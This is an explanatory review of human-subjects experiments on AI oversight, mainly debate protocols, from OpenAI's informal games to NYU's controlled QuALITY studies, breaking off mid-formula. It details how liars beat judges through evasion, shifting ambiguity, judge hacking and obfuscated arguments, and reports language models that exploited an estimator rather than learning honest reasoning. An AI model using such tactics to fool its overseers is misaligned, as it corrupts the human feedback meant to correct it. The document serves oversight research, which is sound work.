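# Human-subjects experimental skills in scalable oversight research

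## Why oversight research needs experiments on people

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that looks for ways weaker supervisors can correctly judge the work of a more capable AI system. Most of these supervisors are people. Developers train current AI models partly on human judgments. A person rates a model's answer or compares it with another, and training pushes the model towards whatever the person preferred. This works as long as the person can tell good work from bad. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Their ratings still shape the model. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) warns that if raters cannot distinguish true outputs from false ones, training will produce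 models that merely sound truthful.

Researchers have proposed aids for the human judge, such as an AI assistant that points out mistakes or a second AI system that argues against the first. Testing the AI system alone cannot show whether such an aid actually helps the judge.

### A judge who has not read the story

Michael and colleagues built an experiment that reproduces the problem on a small scale. A person must answer a question about a science-fiction short story without access to the text. Suppose the question is why a pilot turned back, and the possible answers are that the ship was damaged or that the pilot had lost their nerve. Two other people have the full text, and each argues for a different answer, only one of which is right. They can write anything, true or false, but they can also reveal short passages from the story, which the software highlights to show they are genuine.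 The person without the story reads the exchange, asks questions, and decides when to stop and which answer to believe.

That person is the judge. A language model can do the same job, so "human judge" and "LLM judge" distinguish the two where the difference matters. The ground truth is the correct answer, which the experimenters know and hide from the judge. The protocol is the fixed rules of the exchange, such as who writes when and how much of the story they may quote. The debaters can see material that the judge cannot, which is called an information asymmetry. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) had suggested using this asymmetry as a stand-in for superior ability, because experimenters cannot easily find a debater who "thinks better" than the judge by a wide margin, but they can arrange for one who "knows more". Fiction works well for this because general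 knowledge is of almost no help in guessing what happened to an invented pilot.

In the debate protocol just described, two debaters argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. To test whether the second debater helps, the experimenters compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong about half the time, and the judge may ask questions. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst case of ordinary training on human ratings, where one expert of unknown honesty addresses one person who cannot check the expert's claims. They also doubled the adviser's length limits so that judges in both protocols could receive the same amount of argument and quotation per round. Otherwise, judges might have scored better under debate only because they had seen more of the story.

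### Why the judge decides whether debate works

In the original proposal, AI systems debate by taking turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards each system for winning. Irving and colleagues based the scheme on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, honesty is the winning strategy, and systems trained to win should become honest.

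They supported the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. The analogy replaces the human judge with a fast algorithm H. On its own, H can answer only questions in the class P, which a computer can solve in a reasonable (polynomial) number of steps. If an agent offers an argument x for its answer to question q, H only has to check the argument, and can answer questions in the larger class NP. If an opponent can then reply with y, the first agent wins only if it has an argument that H accepts whatever the reply (∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)). Each further turn adds another "there exists" or "for all", and with polynomially many turns, perfect play settles every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

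The theorem uses a judge chosen to suit the problem, but human judges can't be tailored in this way. They are subject to biases such as belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion matches what one already believed. Irving and colleagues listed this bias first among their reasons to worry. They also wrote that whether lying is harder than refuting a lie is an empirical question in any particular setting.

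Their own first experiment involved no people. The judge was an image classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit, and two programs that saw the whole image argued for different digits by choosing which pixels to reveal. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time on random pixels and 88.9% of the time after a debate. About half of that gain came from requiring the lying program to name its false digit in advance; without this rule, accuracy was 74.4%. On random pixels the classifier's mistakes were scattered over many digits, but successful lies clustered on 8 and 9, because it was easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. This is a simple case of judge hacking, which means winning by exploiting a judge's predictable errors instead of by being right. Researchers can find a classifier's weak spots by tabulating its mistakes, but to find those of human judges they first need to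 run experiments on people.

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) generalized this argument and called for social scientists to join the work. They reasoned that a capable judge can follow an argument that the judge could never have come up with, and that an honest debater can show the judge which facts to check. But if a judge accepts any statement that flatters a prejudice, debaters have a reason to supply such statements, and more skilled debaters make the outcome worse. Debate therefore amplifies a judge's strengths and weaknesses, and there should be a threshold of judging ability above which the method works and below which it fails.

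In a talk in London in 2018, Askell had described the same threshold in terms of "rationality and goodness". People who learn that a decision of theirs was biased and want to correct it give the AI system better feedback next time, while people whom the system can win over by appealing to their worst instincts give it worse feedback. Askell called the idea speculative, and Irving and Askell called it "only intuition". They noted that the region between success and failure might be very wide, or that the threshold might differ so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them. If the threshold does differ that much, experimenters could learn little about judges' accuracy on one kind of question from their accuracy on another.

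Research on forecasting gives some reason to hope that judges can improve. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's studies, some amateurs predicted world events better than many professionals and kept doing so for years, and brief training in probability still improved ordinary forecasters' results a year or two later. Irving and Askell wondered whether researchers could find or train "superjudges" in the same way, and whether skill at judging carries over from one subject to another.

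### People in place of the AI systems

In 2019 no AI system could hold a serious debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play the part of the AI systems until one could. The idea comes from "Wizard of Oz" studies in human-computer interaction research, in which a hidden person operates what looks like a working machine. In Irving and Askell's version, however, the participants would know that their opponents were human. An experiment with two human debaters and a human judge needs no machine learning, and any competent experimental psychologist could run it.

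Language models can now argue at length, so the original reason for using people in their place mostly no longer applies to simple forms of debate. AISI still recommends human stand-ins wherever models cannot yet carry out a protocol, and it asks for human trials of a newer scheme, prover-estimator debate.

A debate experiment should test whether the honest side wins when both sides argue as well as they can, but people standing in for AI debaters may lie badly, out of reluctance or lack of practice. If honest debaters beat clumsy liars, that is no evidence about a system trained to win. Experimenters must therefore train or select good debaters before they measure the judges, and may have to start again whenever they change the task. The findings must also carry over from human debaters to AI ones, which Irving and Askell admitted was "a hard ask". They expected comparisons between protocols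 to carry over better than absolute accuracy figures. They also thought that failures might be more believable than successes, which seems right, because judges whom a human amateur can fool are unlikely to do better against a stronger opponent.

### What makes a task useful

Irving and Askell, who had tried a few informal debates themselves, drew up nine requirements for the questions in such an experiment. Some let researchers score the result. Researchers must know the true answer independently of the debate, even though the method is meant for questions where nobody knows the answer, and they need enough questions, judges and debaters to tell a real effect from chance.

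Others make sure that the judge needs the debate to decide. The false answer must be plausible, or the honest debater wins for uninteresting reasons. The debaters must know more than the judge, or the judge could simply answer the question directly. The complete case for the right answer must be too long to fit within the debate, so that the outcome depends on the exchange rather than on one side writing out a proof. The judge must also be able to check some of the facts. If two debaters have seen a coin land and the judge has not, for example, a debate about the result is not useful because the judge has nothing to check their claims against.

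For the experiment to be relevant to AI systems, the debate must contain no "tells", which are signs of human lying such as tone of voice, eye contact or a long pause, because an AI debater would not show them. In the story experiment, dishonest debaters often took longer to write, so Michael and colleagues withheld each round's speeches until both were finished. The last two items on the list are more preferences than requirements. Ideally, the questions would touch a known human bias and resemble those people will want to ask AI systems.

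These requirements conflict. If a question has an agreed answer, the judge can often guess it. Experts who know enough to debate a hard scientific question are scarce, and few have practised deceiving anyone about it, so more realistic experiments produce less data. The short stories meet most of the requirements, but they give the debaters an artificial advantage, which a judge could remove by spending half an hour with the text. When a system reasons better than the person judging it, no amount of reading may be enough to remove its advantage.

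### How a study of people differs from a benchmark run

Most machine-learning evaluation uses benchmarks, in which researchers put a fixed set of questions to a model and count the correct answers. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contrasts this with a randomised trial, which assigns people to conditions by chance and measures the effect on what they do. A researcher who finds a mistake in a benchmark run can correct it and run the same model again from the same starting point, paying only for the computing. Human judges have to be paid, and they can't be returned to their starting point. They differ in ability and effort, get better with practice and worse with fatigue, and form theories about the study's purpose that they may act on. Because judges can't unlearn how a story ends, Michael and colleagues let each participant judge only one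 question per story.

Suppose forty judges are available to compare debate with consultancy. In a between-subjects design, each participant sees only one condition, so twenty judge debates and twenty judge consultancies. The groups cannot influence each other, but one may by chance contain better readers. In a within-subjects design, each participant sees several conditions, here both protocols, with different stories. Researchers can then compare each judge with themselves, which removes much of the variation between people. But judges carry what they learn under the first protocol into the second, and after seeing both they may well guess which one the researchers hope will win. Randomizing the order helps with the learning problem but doesn't stop judges from guessing.

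Studies that involve AI also have hazards of their own. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that participants in the no-AI group may quietly use a chatbot anyway, and that models may change during data collection.

This work therefore requires four skills that machine learning training seldom includes. Recruitment means finding and keeping suitable people, and Irving and Askell could not rule out that alignment would one day need tens of thousands of them. Design covers the choices just described. Reliability measurement shows how much more often different judges agree on the same item than they would by chance, which matters because a protocol whose result depends on who is judging is a poor basis for training. Behavioural statistics are necessary because thirty verdicts from one judge carry less information than thirty verdicts from thirty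 judges, and treating them alike overstates the certainty of the results.

These skills are scarce partly because of what the field values. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Respondents broadly agreed that research on people was valuable, but technical researchers valued it less than the others did. Respondents named time, funding and access to participants as the main obstacles, and many knew little about the methods. Bo and colleagues also remark that scalable oversight studies tend to treat participants as parts of the evaluation pipeline rather than as the subject of study.

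### The argument in 2026

Irving, now at AISI, also co-wrote a newer and broader version of the case, *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal et al., 2026). In 2019, AI systems were too weak to take part in the experiments that mattered. The 2026 paper starts from systems that solve expert-level problems, fail in ways people do not anticipate, and act too fast and too opaquely for easy supervision. It argues that human judgement enters at every stage of making these systems safe, from choosing training data and rating answers to auditing finished systems and monitoring them in use, yet researchers have hardly examined the cognitive and social properties of that judgement.

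Voudouris and colleagues name five bottlenecks in human supervision. The first is biased and context-sensitive judgement. A related workshop proposal, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, gives examples from decades of psychology: an irrelevant third option can change which of two answers people prefer, a number mentioned earlier pulls their estimates towards it, and they often stop looking once they have found something good enough. The second bottleneck is plural and contested values, meaning that people disagree about what a good answer is. The third is limited attention and throughput, because AI systems produce more than people can read. The fourth is limited counterfactual reasoning, since it is difficult to work out what would have happened had a system acted differently. The fifth is expertise-limited verification, where people lack the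 knowledge to check an answer, like the judge who has not read the story.

Debate experiments with known answers are mostly relevant to that last bottleneck and to the first. Debate may even worsen the problem of attention, since a debate takes longer to read than an answer. Where people disagree about values, there may be no ground truth to score a judge against, so an experimenter has to measure something else instead, such as whether judges agree with one another or keep their verdicts after more thought.

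## Exploratory studies in which people play the AI systems

In the first trials of debate with people, small groups of researchers played the roles of the AI systems to find out how a dishonest debater could win. When one did, they changed the rules and played again. They did not try to measure how accurate judges were.

### Games among colleagues at OpenAI

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes several games that Irving, Askell and their colleagues at OpenAI tried. In one, two debaters used a website to argue about a picture of a cat or a dog that the judge could not see. One debater told the truth and the other lied. They could draw rectangles, which the judge could see, to show where they claimed an ear or a paw was. At the end, each debater could reveal a single pixel of the picture. These pixels were the only information the judge received that was guaranteed to be true.

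In the published example, the honest debater points out a dog's floppy ear, and the liar claims that the same patch is a cat's pointed ear. The honest debater replies that part of the cat's head would then have to be where there is only brick. The liar says the cat is behind the bricks, the honest debater names a spot where there would then have to be an edge, and the liar resigns. Honest players won most of the informal games this way, forcing the liar to disagree about smaller and smaller regions.

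A judge could ruin the game, however, by giving each player fifteen seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible. An honest player can read them off the picture, while a liar has to invent them quickly. This trick helps honesty win only because people are slow at making things up, and an AI debater may not be. Irving and Askell were therefore wary of running a full version without a more careful design.

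They also tried debates between experts. Two debaters who knew theoretical computer science argued about whether the class P is probably equal to BPP, the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time if it may make random choices and occasionally be wrong. They could cite a snippet of a definition from Wikipedia, but not a page that answered the question. To avoid giving away who was lying, the debaters wrote the transcript with very little input from the layperson judging in the room, then showed it to several other laypeople. Even the judge in the room picked the liar. That judge had misunderstood the question in a way that would have been easy to clear up, but the honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking and never corrected the mistake.

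In the next expert debate, the judge could ask questions throughout. The subject was how fast a quantum computer can solve Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a circuit of "and", "or" and "not" gates has any input that makes its output true. Nobody has proved the answer, but both debaters believed the time grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The liar claimed it grows only as the square. Each debater could truthfully cite one sentence from Wikipedia, but anything else they wrote could be false. After various tangents, the debate narrowed to one step of the liar's supposed algorithm. The honest debater cited Wikipedia for the rule that the probabilities of all outcomes must add up to one, and showed that they would not after this step.

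Several other people then read the transcript, in case the first judge had picked up on facial expressions. The questionnaire asked how confident they were before and after reading, how useful the judge's questions were, and how the debate compared with the earlier one. Everyone picked the honest debater. Irving and Askell did not offer this as data, and it would be weak data because they had changed both the question and the judge's role, either of which could explain the better result.

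### The Reflection-Humans team

In the second half of 2019, an OpenAI team called Reflection-Humans turned such games into a research programme. Its main researchers were Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Irving. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the team's aim as finding rules under which a layperson's verdict would reward experts for correct answers.

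The team first planned something like a conventional experiment. Two debaters would take turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, and many workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, would judge the transcripts. The team would compare their accuracy with that of judges who had seen nothing and judges who had read a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. But the workers rushed, so the team switched to better judges who could question the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when very smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them, so careless judging was not the whole problem.

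The team then replaced statistical comparisons with a simpler target. Judges should pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate, and everyone involved should feel that the liar was at a fundamental disadvantage. In theory, honesty has a systematic advantage in debate, so a protocol that beat a baseline by a few points would still have done worse than the theory predicted. The new target was also much quicker to check. Because failures were still so easy to find, the researchers and their contractors did most of the debating and judging themselves. In 2021, Barnes told Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, that "experiments is a slightly strong word" for this work.

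Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. One problem is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The level stays the same, because the floating ice displaces its own weight of water. Attentive judges often got the answer wrong, even though the debaters understood it well.

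### How dishonest debaters won

In free-text debates, liars mostly won by being evasive. For example, when an honest debater asked what would happen if the ice in the problem had frozen unevenly, the liar pretended not to understand and asked a new question. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered. Liars could also win by breaking the problem down in a misleading way. Every later claim could then be true and still lead to the wrong answer, and the honest debater spent the debate attacking the liar's framing.

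The team responded with a more rigid structure. Both debaters wrote their arguments at the same time, each with two to four claims in at most 250 characters. Each debater then objected to parts of the other's argument, and the other could concede or challenge each objection. One challenged objection became the sole subject of the next round, and this repeated until the debate reached a very narrow claim. Whoever won that last round won the debate. This procedure, called recursion, lets a judge settle a large question by examining one narrow claim.

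It also made ambiguous wording more useful to liars. In a debate about a melting iceberg that contained air, a liar argued that once the air escaped, the iceberg would sink lower and its displacement would increase, so the water would spill over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice with its air. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill over. The liar switched to whichever meaning suited the part of the argument under attack, and the honest debater could rarely explain the switch within the character limit.

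The team's remedy was cross-examination. Developers can save a copy of an AI debater at any moment, so an opponent could question a copy saved just after the debater made a statement. That copy would not know which part of the argument had since come under attack. Barnes and colleagues give the example of a liar who claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The liar argues that there are three up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. The opponent asks the copy whether "between" includes 5. If it does, the argument counts 5 twice, and if it doesn't, the second count is wrong. A copy that answers at random will sooner or later contradict itself, and the opponent can quote the contradiction to the judge. The questioning takes place outside the main debate, so it takes up little of the judge's time. In the complexity-theory analogy, cross-examination extends debate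 from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE and includes problems whose proofs may be exponentially long.

A human debater can't be copied, so the researchers devised two substitutes. In the first, a debater who gets an unexpected answer can take the debate back to the relevant round. The opponent commits to an answer, and they replay the debate from there. This requires good faith, because a losing debater could keep going back indefinitely. The second substitute puts two people on each side, one of whom leaves the room before the debate. If a debater suspects the opponent of changing the meaning of a phrase, the opponent's partner comes in, reads the debate only up to the disputed statement, and answers the same question. The challenger's partner then has to guess which answer came from whom, and a correct guess wins the debate. The researchers had not tested this version when they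 published the rules, and a side that expects to lose can exploit it by issuing a challenge and guessing blindly, which wins half the time. A later version drops the guess and just lets the opponent's partner answer.

Barnes and colleagues wrote that cross-examination seemed to help in practice, and gave worked examples. They did not report comparing debates with and without it, so its benefit to human judges is plausible but unmeasured.

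The team fixed other loopholes in the same way. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes liars who could prolong a debate indefinitely by returning to the same question. The new rule made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose the next subject. An honest debater regains those points by reaching the flaw, while a liar who faces a sound argument keeps losing them. Liars could also gain by exaggerating probabilities. If a claim is 98% likely to be true and the liar says 99.99%, simply checking whose probability was closer to the outcome will favour the liar 98% of the time. The team therefore scored debaters by how well their stated probabilities fitted the outcome, with a heavy penalty for being confidently wrong.

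### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

No change of rules stopped dishonest debaters from using arguments so long and confusing that neither side knew where they went wrong. If the honest debater couldn't point to a flaw in an argument, the judge had to assume that it was sound. Barnes once played both sides of a question about water squirting from pipes and was fairly sure that the dishonest argument was mistaken, but could not find the mistake.

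Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument and describe how to build one. To defend a false claim F, the liar picks a statement A that, as far as either debater can tell, is as likely to be true as false. The liar then asserts both A and "if A, then F". Because F is false, exactly one of these is false (the first if A is false, the second if A is true), but neither debater knows which. The liar then defends each of them in the same way, using new statements. Each round doubles the number of steps, and still only one of them is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 steps, and an honest debater who picks one at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the flaw.

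In the physics debates, liars did this less formally, by choosing sub-claims that an honest debater could plausibly have made. Barnes and Christiano built such arguments about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string, and believed they could do so for every physics question they had studied. Judges cannot simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones can be just as long. One honest argument already had more than twenty steps when only one of its branches had reached a claim the judge could decide. In such arguments the two sides may barely disagree about any one step, and the judge would often need to be at least 99% sure of that step to favour the honest side. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable to expect.

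This matters for AI because a system may reach a correct answer for reasons that cannot be laid out in steps a layperson can check. The evidence that people can exploit the problem at will is weaker. Barnes told Filan that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" it. They had written a number of these arguments and found them convincing on review, but had not systematically tested whether other experts could spot the flaw.

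### Dividing a question among many people

Researchers have used people to act out iterated amplification as well as debate. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard question into easier ones, and an AI system learns to imitate the combined result. The research organisation Ought tested the human part in its Factored Cognition project. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes teams of people splitting questions into parts and reassembling the answers.

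Amplification trials are harder to organise than debates. Barnes explained to Filan that each participant must work on one part without knowing the rest, so a question with thirty parts needs thirty people, while a debate follows a single path and needs only three. Amplification also has its own form of obfuscation. In a comment on the debate update, Barnes pointed out that a question can be split into parts that the system cannot answer, and that it may be impossible to tell this from a good split without checking everything.

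### Separating flaws in the protocol from flaws in the trial

A participant who argues dishonestly may win because of the protocol, a badly worded question or an inattentive judge. Much of the skill in these studies lies in telling these causes apart. Researchers do this partly by piloting, or running a procedure on a small scale to find faults before relying on its results. The Reflection-Humans team dropped a question about slinky springs because neither the debaters nor the researchers could convincingly explain the behaviour that videos clearly showed. Other questions looked sound until someone tried to write the dishonest argument and found a reasonable case for a different answer. To stop debates from turning into disputes about wording, the team added a "question-definer", who explained what the problem meant but saw neither the debate nor the answer.

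The selection of judges also needs piloting. When the team recruited judges through the online platform Positly, many of their judgements were poor. The team then accepted only people who answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. The second condition excluded people who might know enough physics to judge without the debate.

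Debriefing means talking to participants after a session about what they understood and why they acted as they did. In psychology it also includes telling them the study's purpose. In the P and BPP debate, the verdict alone would have suggested that the liar had argued better. Debriefing showed the researchers that the judge had misunderstood the question and needed a way to ask about it.

People playing dishonest debaters need practice and a reason to try. If a protocol seemed to work, the Reflection-Humans team planned to attack it using harder questions, outside attackers and cash bounties. Obfuscated arguments are a particular challenge because, as Barnes noted, people may not be naturally good at producing them even if AI systems are.

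Hiding signs that a human debater is lying can conflict with keeping the judge informed. In the P and BPP debate, limiting contact between the judge and the debaters reduced these signs but left a misunderstanding uncorrected. The quantum debate handled this better by having one judge ask questions while others read only the text, although the text could still show how the debaters had reacted to the first judge.

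The Reflection-Humans team repeatedly ran debates, described a failure as precisely as it could, and designed a rule to prevent it. Its published protocol combined recursion, simultaneous moves and cross-examination, and its reports give examples of failures rather than win rates for each version. This saved effort and was a sensible way to find the next failure. But to learn what each rule does and which are worth keeping, researchers would have to remove them one at a time.

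### How much a small trial can prove

One debate is enough to show that a protocol can fail. If the judge is attentive and understands the question, and a capable honest debater does their best but still loses, then the protocol does not guarantee that the honest debater will win.

The experiments don't show how often the failure would occur, because the researchers chose the questions for being troublesome and the liars were looking for weak points. A run of honest wins doesn't show that a protocol works either. If honest debaters won twenty independent debates in a row, the true rate of dishonest wins could still plausibly be as high as 14%, and that figure applies only to liars of the same skill. Barnes did not expect human trials to provide strong assurance about powerful AI systems. Barnes told Filan it was more hopeful to combine the trials with arguments for why a rule excludes a whole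 class of dishonest strategies.

### Tests still on the list

UK AISI lists several trials of this kind among the open problems for *The Alignment Project*, its grant fund. It asks for small studies to improve the design of later ones, and for tests of whether slight changes to the inputs of an oversight protocol can drastically change the outcome. AISI was not aware of any earlier work on such tests. The fund awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round and has since closed to applications.

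AISI also wants researchers to replicate the benefit of cross-examination, which later human debate studies such as that of Michael and colleagues left out. No one appears to have done this yet. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) collected 507 decisions from human judges, but its AI debaters wrote a fixed three turns each and could not cross-examine one another. The main practical obstacle is smaller now that human judges can watch debates between language models. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a form of cross-examination for AI debaters in which one side erases the other's memory of the current debate and asks it to commit to whether a proposition is true. An experimenter could do this directly, without partners waiting outside the room.

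The third protocol test on AISI's list is prover-estimator debate, which Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed to handle obfuscated arguments. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), one debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, states how probable each smaller claim is and doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover then chooses which of the smaller claims to pursue, and human judgement decides the last round. A dishonest prover who doesn't know where the flaw is can't tell which of the estimator's probabilities are too high or too low, so it gains almost nothing by lying.

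Honest provers can win only if their arguments are stable, meaning that tiny changes in those probabilities don't change the conclusion. Many long arguments fail this condition because one wrong step ruins them. Barnes praised the mathematics but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for such methods.

No published study seems to have tried prover-estimator debate with people. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports the first full implementation with language models, trained by reinforcement learning on long texts with checkable answers. The models consistently failed to learn truthful reasoning. They exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into strategies that conveyed no information, even though the rewards followed the theory. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to training, which did not find the honest strategy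 that the theory recommends. Human players could understand that strategy and adopt it on purpose, so a trial with people could test whether the honest strategy wins when both sides know how to play.

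## Controlled experiments with human debaters

The OpenAI games showed how debates go wrong, but nobody had measured how often judges reached the right answer with and without a debate. That requires a controlled experiment, in which some judges get the aid being tested, others get everything except that aid, and researchers compare their accuracy. A group at New York University (NYU) published three such experiments with human-written arguments in 2022 and 2023. In the 2022 studies, the arguments made no difference to judges' accuracy. In the 2023 study, judges were ten percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy.

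All three used QuALITY, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about texts of around 5,000 words, mostly science-fiction stories. The researchers kept only the right answer and one tempting wrong answer for each question, so a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

### Quotations helped, arguments did not

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired fourteen freelance writers to read the stories. For each question, a writer argued for one answer in at most 500 characters and picked one to three short quotations to support it. The writers did not learn which answers were correct until the verdicts came back. They earned 10 cents each time a judge chose a correct answer they had defended and 50 cents for a wrong one, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

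The judges were 194 workers on Mechanical Turk. They could open the story for only 90 seconds, which is enough to search for a few words and skim around them. In some tasks they saw only the story, and in others they also saw the writers' quotations for both answers, with or without the arguments.

About half the questions had a wrong answer that hurried readers often chose and careful readers rated the best decoy. Judges answered these questions correctly 68.0% of the time with the story alone and 73.3% with the quotations, but adding arguments to the quotations did not improve accuracy further (71.7%). The three conditions ranked the same way on the other questions.

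Without the quotations-only condition, the researchers could easily have compared the story alone with the full package, seen a gain of nearly four points, and wrongly credited it to debate. A good control condition differs from the tested condition only in the thing being tested.

Each worker completed tasks under all three conditions, one after another, and the researchers balanced the order across workers (counterbalancing). Workers got about four points more accurate as they did more tasks. This gain was as large as the differences between conditions, so if everyone had started with the story alone and finished with the arguments, the effect of practice could have been mistaken for a benefit of debate. No worker saw the same question under two conditions.

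In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 workers said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them misleading. This was a reasonable choice, but it means the debate condition barely tested debate for nearly a quarter of those surveyed. Judges were also slightly more likely to choose an answer with a longer argument, although right and wrong answers had arguments of similar length.

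### Adding a counter-argument

Neither argument in that study responded to the other, so a judge had to find the flaw in the dishonest one without help. For *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore paid new writers to rebut the existing arguments. They also wanted better judges, so they tried out 32 freelancers, kept the more accurate half, and gave them five minutes per judgement instead of 90 seconds. Each judge answered once after the opening arguments and again after the counter-arguments, and could abstain both times. In the control condition, judges saw the story and quotations without any arguments.

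Judges were right 72.8% of the time and wrong 20.4% after the opening arguments, compared with 74.8% and 17.1% without arguments. Judges who also read the counter-arguments were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. None of the differences between judging with and without arguments was statistically significant. With only sixteen judges, the study could have missed a small benefit, though judges did slightly worse with arguments.

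Poorly written arguments are an unlikely explanation. Members of the research team read four of the stories and rated each argument against the best case they could imagine making. Every type of argument averaged above 7 out of 10, and at least 85% of the counter-arguments clearly answered the argument they were meant to rebut. The questions may be part of the problem, because some asked about matters of interpretation, such as a story's mood, where a good case exists for both answers and the honest writer has less of an advantage.

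### Two debaters against one adviser

Michael and colleagues then changed almost every part of the design at once, including hiding the story from the judges and comparing debate with consultancy. Nineteen people took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the NYU debate team, six were researchers on the project, and one was a master's student with six years of training in Jewish legal argument. In a debate, each speech could run to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of verified quotation. In 91% of debates, the judge's opening probability for either answer was between 45% and 55%, so judges began with little idea which answer was correct.

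Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The p-value was 0.04, meaning that if the protocols were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in 25. Debate's true advantage could plausibly range from almost nothing to about twenty percentage points. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds, compared with 4.0 for consultancies.

Debates revealed less of the story to judges than consultancies did, 3.5% on average compared with 5.8%. Michael and colleagues suggest that debaters can rely less on quotations because a claim becomes more credible when an informed opponent has had the chance to refute it and failed. Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

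Mistakes in debates had other causes. In 46% of them, the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence, and in 25% the judge had stopped after a single round, before the debaters could rebut each other. The researchers expect better debaters and more patient judges to make fewer of these mistakes, but more skilled consultants to hide evidence better. That is plausible, though better debaters would also be better at lying.

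### Who judged what, and when

Random assignment evens out differences between people and occasions. Michael and colleagues assigned answers to debaters at random, but they did not assign sessions to protocols at random. They began collecting debates in February 2023 and only developed the consultancy condition in June, and some participants joined or left in between. Differences between the spring and summer sessions therefore confound the comparison of debate with consultancy.

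It is hard to say which protocol this timing favoured. By summer the judges had more practice overall, which should have helped consultancy, but most of that practice was in judging debates, and they were still learning how to question a lone adviser. The researchers fitted a statistical model that adjusted for differences in skill between judges, and the gap remained statistically significant, but only just (p = 0.049). The model did not adjust for what each judge had learned over time. If both protocols had been ready at the start, the software could have randomly assigned one to each session.

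The judges' learning was partly by design. They found out the right answer after every session, and the group met regularly to discuss what had gone wrong. This suited a study of debate between skilled players, but whenever judges improve during a study, researchers need to spread the conditions evenly throughout it.

Blinding means withholding information that could bias a result. Participants could not see who else was in a session until they had filled in a feedback form, which asked them to guess who the others were. The guesses are a useful check on blinding in a small group, where people may recognise one another's writing. Judges could not be blinded to the protocol because they could tell whether they had one adviser or two debaters. Six participants were also on the research team and knew what it hoped to find.

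The two most accurate judges, who also co-wrote the study, were right in all 36 debates they judged. Without those debates, debate accuracy would fall to about 80%, although a fair comparison would also have to leave out the same two judges' consultancies. Researchers who designed a task can raise the measured accuracy without cheating, because they understand the task better than other people and try harder at it. A larger study could exclude them as judges.

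Speaking order can also bias a debate. In a pilot, Michael and colleagues settled on simultaneous opening statements, because the first speaker would frame the story, and a dishonest debater who spoke second could build a false account around the honest one. In later rounds, debater A always spoke before debater B, but which of them defended the right answer was random, so neither honest nor dishonest debaters systematically got the last word.

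### Rewarding honest confidence

Judges' confidence matters because a developer could act on the confident verdicts and set aside the doubtful ones. But people don't always report their confidence accurately. In the two-turn study, judges used a seven-position slider that ran from certainty in one answer to certainty in the other, with abstention in the middle. At first, a fully confident verdict gained 60 cents if right and lost 60 cents if wrong, while abstaining earned 15 cents. A judge who was 60% sure would average 12 cents by claiming full confidence (0.6 × 60 − 0.4 × 60), so abstaining paid better.

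Even so, judges abstained only 7% to 8% of the time. In a survey, several said they disliked looking indecisive or thought the job was to pick an answer. Parrish and colleagues then changed the payments to favour abstaining unless a judge was at least 75% sure. They also told the judges that abstaining was far better than being wrong, and promised not to drop anyone for abstaining often. Abstentions rose to between 20% and 26%. Wrong answers fell to about 13%, but right answers also fell, to between 61% and 67%. Because the payments and the instructions changed together, the study cannot separate their effects.

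Michael and colleagues asked for a probability instead and scored it with the formula

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

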